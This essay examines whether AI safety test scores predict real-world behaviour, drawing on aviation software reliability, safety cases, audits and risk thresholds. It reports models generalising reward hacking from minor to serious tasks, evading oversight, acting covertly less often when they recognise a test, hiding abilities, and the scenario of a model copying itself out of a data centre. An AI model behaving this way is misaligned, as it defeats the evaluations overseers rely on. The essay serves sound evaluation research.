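Testers can't try every situation, but they may not have to if a model's conduct in small matters predicts its conduct in large ones. There is some evidence that it does. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight, from 23 to 50 percent.

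A regulator that catches a model cheating on trivial tasks therefore has reason to worry about how it will behave on important ones. Finding no cheating is weaker evidence that the model is safe. The experiment shows that bad habits spread, but a model without those habits might still do something terrible in a situation unlike any in the test. All the tasks were also artificial and similar in structure, so the experiment only shows habits spreading between similar tasks.

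### How aviation deals with rare failures

Aviation regulators faced the problem of rare, severe failures decades ago. They expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support the claim that a system meets that limit. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or 1,000 computers running side by side about 342 years.

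Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached this conclusion in a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also argued that having separate teams write several programs for the same job does not solve the problem. If two programs each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a billion hours. Testing each program to the 32,000-hour level is feasible. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that the failures are independent would take as long as testing the pair together.

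Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result that year by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no other information, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a chance of about

*t* / (*t* + *x*)

of surviving another *x* hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the next 10 look very safe, at 99 percent, while the chance of another 1,000 is only even.

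Regulators therefore assess flight software by how the manufacturer developed it, not by a measured failure rate. They usually use a standard called DO-178C, which is stricter for software whose failure could do more harm. The most critical software has to meet 71 objectives. For example, engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test the effect of every condition in every decision the program makes.

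Nobody has shown that meeting these objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Airline software has an excellent record, but checking software against its requirements doesn't reveal errors in the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, the flight-control software met its requirements, but those requirements allowed it to push the nose of the aircraft down in response to a single faulty sensor.

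Checks on the development process offer less assurance for AI than for aircraft. Engineers write flight software and can explain what each part is for. A language model gets its behavior from training, so an assessor can inspect the data, the training methods and the company's procedures but can't trace an action back to a requirement. Process checks are still worth having because they can reveal problems that a score can't, such as a company having trained its model on the test questions.

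### Models that recognize a test

Flight software also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model that can recognize tests may not. Such a model might misbehave in 20 percent of the cases it takes for real use and never in those it takes for tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real use for tests, it will misbehave in 2 percent of tests and 18 percent of real cases. It would then pass a 95 percent mark that it fails in practice, and a longer test would only measure the 2 percent more precisely. Of the ways the four premises can fail, evaluation awareness is therefore the most damaging, because it undermines the inference from the test sample to everyday use.

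In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. When they paired a random test with a random real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Also in 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13 percent of the conversations in an automated audit.

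These rates can't be compared, because Needham and colleagues asked the models directly and Anthropic counted spontaneous remarks. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring methods. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, as the model in Google's training run took shortcuts without mentioning them. Companies have since replaced the tested models with more capable ones, which are probably better at recognizing tests.

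Recognizing a test is harmless unless it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it does comes from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, which in 2025 trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop acting covertly against instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, which would satisfy a 1 percent limit. But the model acted covertly less often when its reasoning mentioned a test than when it didn't, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the tests.

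A newer experiment, *Why do models task game*, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affect whether it games a task. Google now includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Testers can make tests harder to recognize. If the imaginary model could only guess whether it was being tested, it would misbehave in 10 percent of both tests and real cases, and it would fail. Testers can replay real conversations, or suppress the internal signals that a model produces when it recognizes a test. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests. These methods work best for everyday conduct. It's much harder to convincingly imitate a rare, high-stakes opportunity, such as a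 chance for a model to copy itself out of a company's data center, so evaluation awareness does the most harm in those situations.

### Scores inside a safety case

Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent in 10 of 100 realistic requests, the regulator has found a real problem, whatever the model does elsewhere. Pass marks can therefore keep products with known failures off the market, even if they can't certify the ones that pass.

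A passing score is more informative when other evidence suggests that the result will hold in real use. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) makes this kind of argument about the risk of sabotage by its own model. It claims, among other things, that the model is weak at deception on complex tasks and lacks consistent dangerous goals. Test results support both claims, and the report considers whether deception could have distorted the evidence for each.

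The claim about weak abilities is useful because it depends less on the model's motives. A model that can't carry out a complicated sabotage plan is fairly safe even if testers have misjudged its goals. But a model might hide an ability, or the testers might fail to bring it out. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't highly confident in how well it elicited these abilities. The argument will also weaken as models become more capable.

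A company that writes its own safety case can leave out awkward evidence, so the case is only as trustworthy as whoever checks it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. The proposal also covers models that a company uses only internally, which a test of its public products would miss. An auditor's conclusion would expire automatically when an assumption behind it stops being true, whereas a product that meets a pass mark usually stays certified until the next test.

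### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A threshold can also apply to an estimate of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a certain amount. A capability threshold, which companies already use in their safety policies, applies only to what the model can do.

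Koessler and her coauthors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they address what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

Yu and colleagues take a small step from test scores toward risk estimates. They multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of prompts about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic ones. By their estimate, it would answer about 11 self-harm prompts and 69 hateful or toxic ones per million queries. The second failure would therefore occur about six times as often as the first, though the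 refusal rates differ by less than three points. The estimate still needs a measure of severity, since one answer about self-harm may do more damage than many insults. Of the 210 test sets in the review, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves these choices to the companies that sign it. For each major risk, including loss of control over a model, a company must define measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, or justify another criterion. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of its own assessment. Much like the AI Act on accuracy, the code requires a threshold but doesn't set the number. The margin is a sensible response to evaluation awareness, but nobody knows how large it should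 be.

Companies have also begun to treat misalignment less tentatively. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas of risk and describes only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. The report on Gemini 4 Argon, published eleven months later, has a full chapter on loss of control, with capability assessments, an alignment assessment and a list of the key assumptions behind its conclusions.

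### Judgment behind a company's threshold

Even if a threshold looks precise, somebody has to decide whether a model has reached it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Claude Sonnet 4. The system card describes the decision as "informed by" the company's tests, which suggests that a score alone did not settle it.

Judgment played a larger part in November 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company announced that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

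If a company waits for a measured result, its safeguards may come too late, so it has good reason to act on a forecast. But a decision based on a forecast is hard to check, because outsiders can't recalculate a company's expectations the way they can recount wrong answers on a test.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had published its own assessment five days earlier, using Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers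 speed up.

A month earlier, Google had reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. The two companies may be progressing at different rates, or they may mean different things by acceleration. A common metric would help outsiders tell which, but companies would still have to decide how far ahead of the measured number to act.
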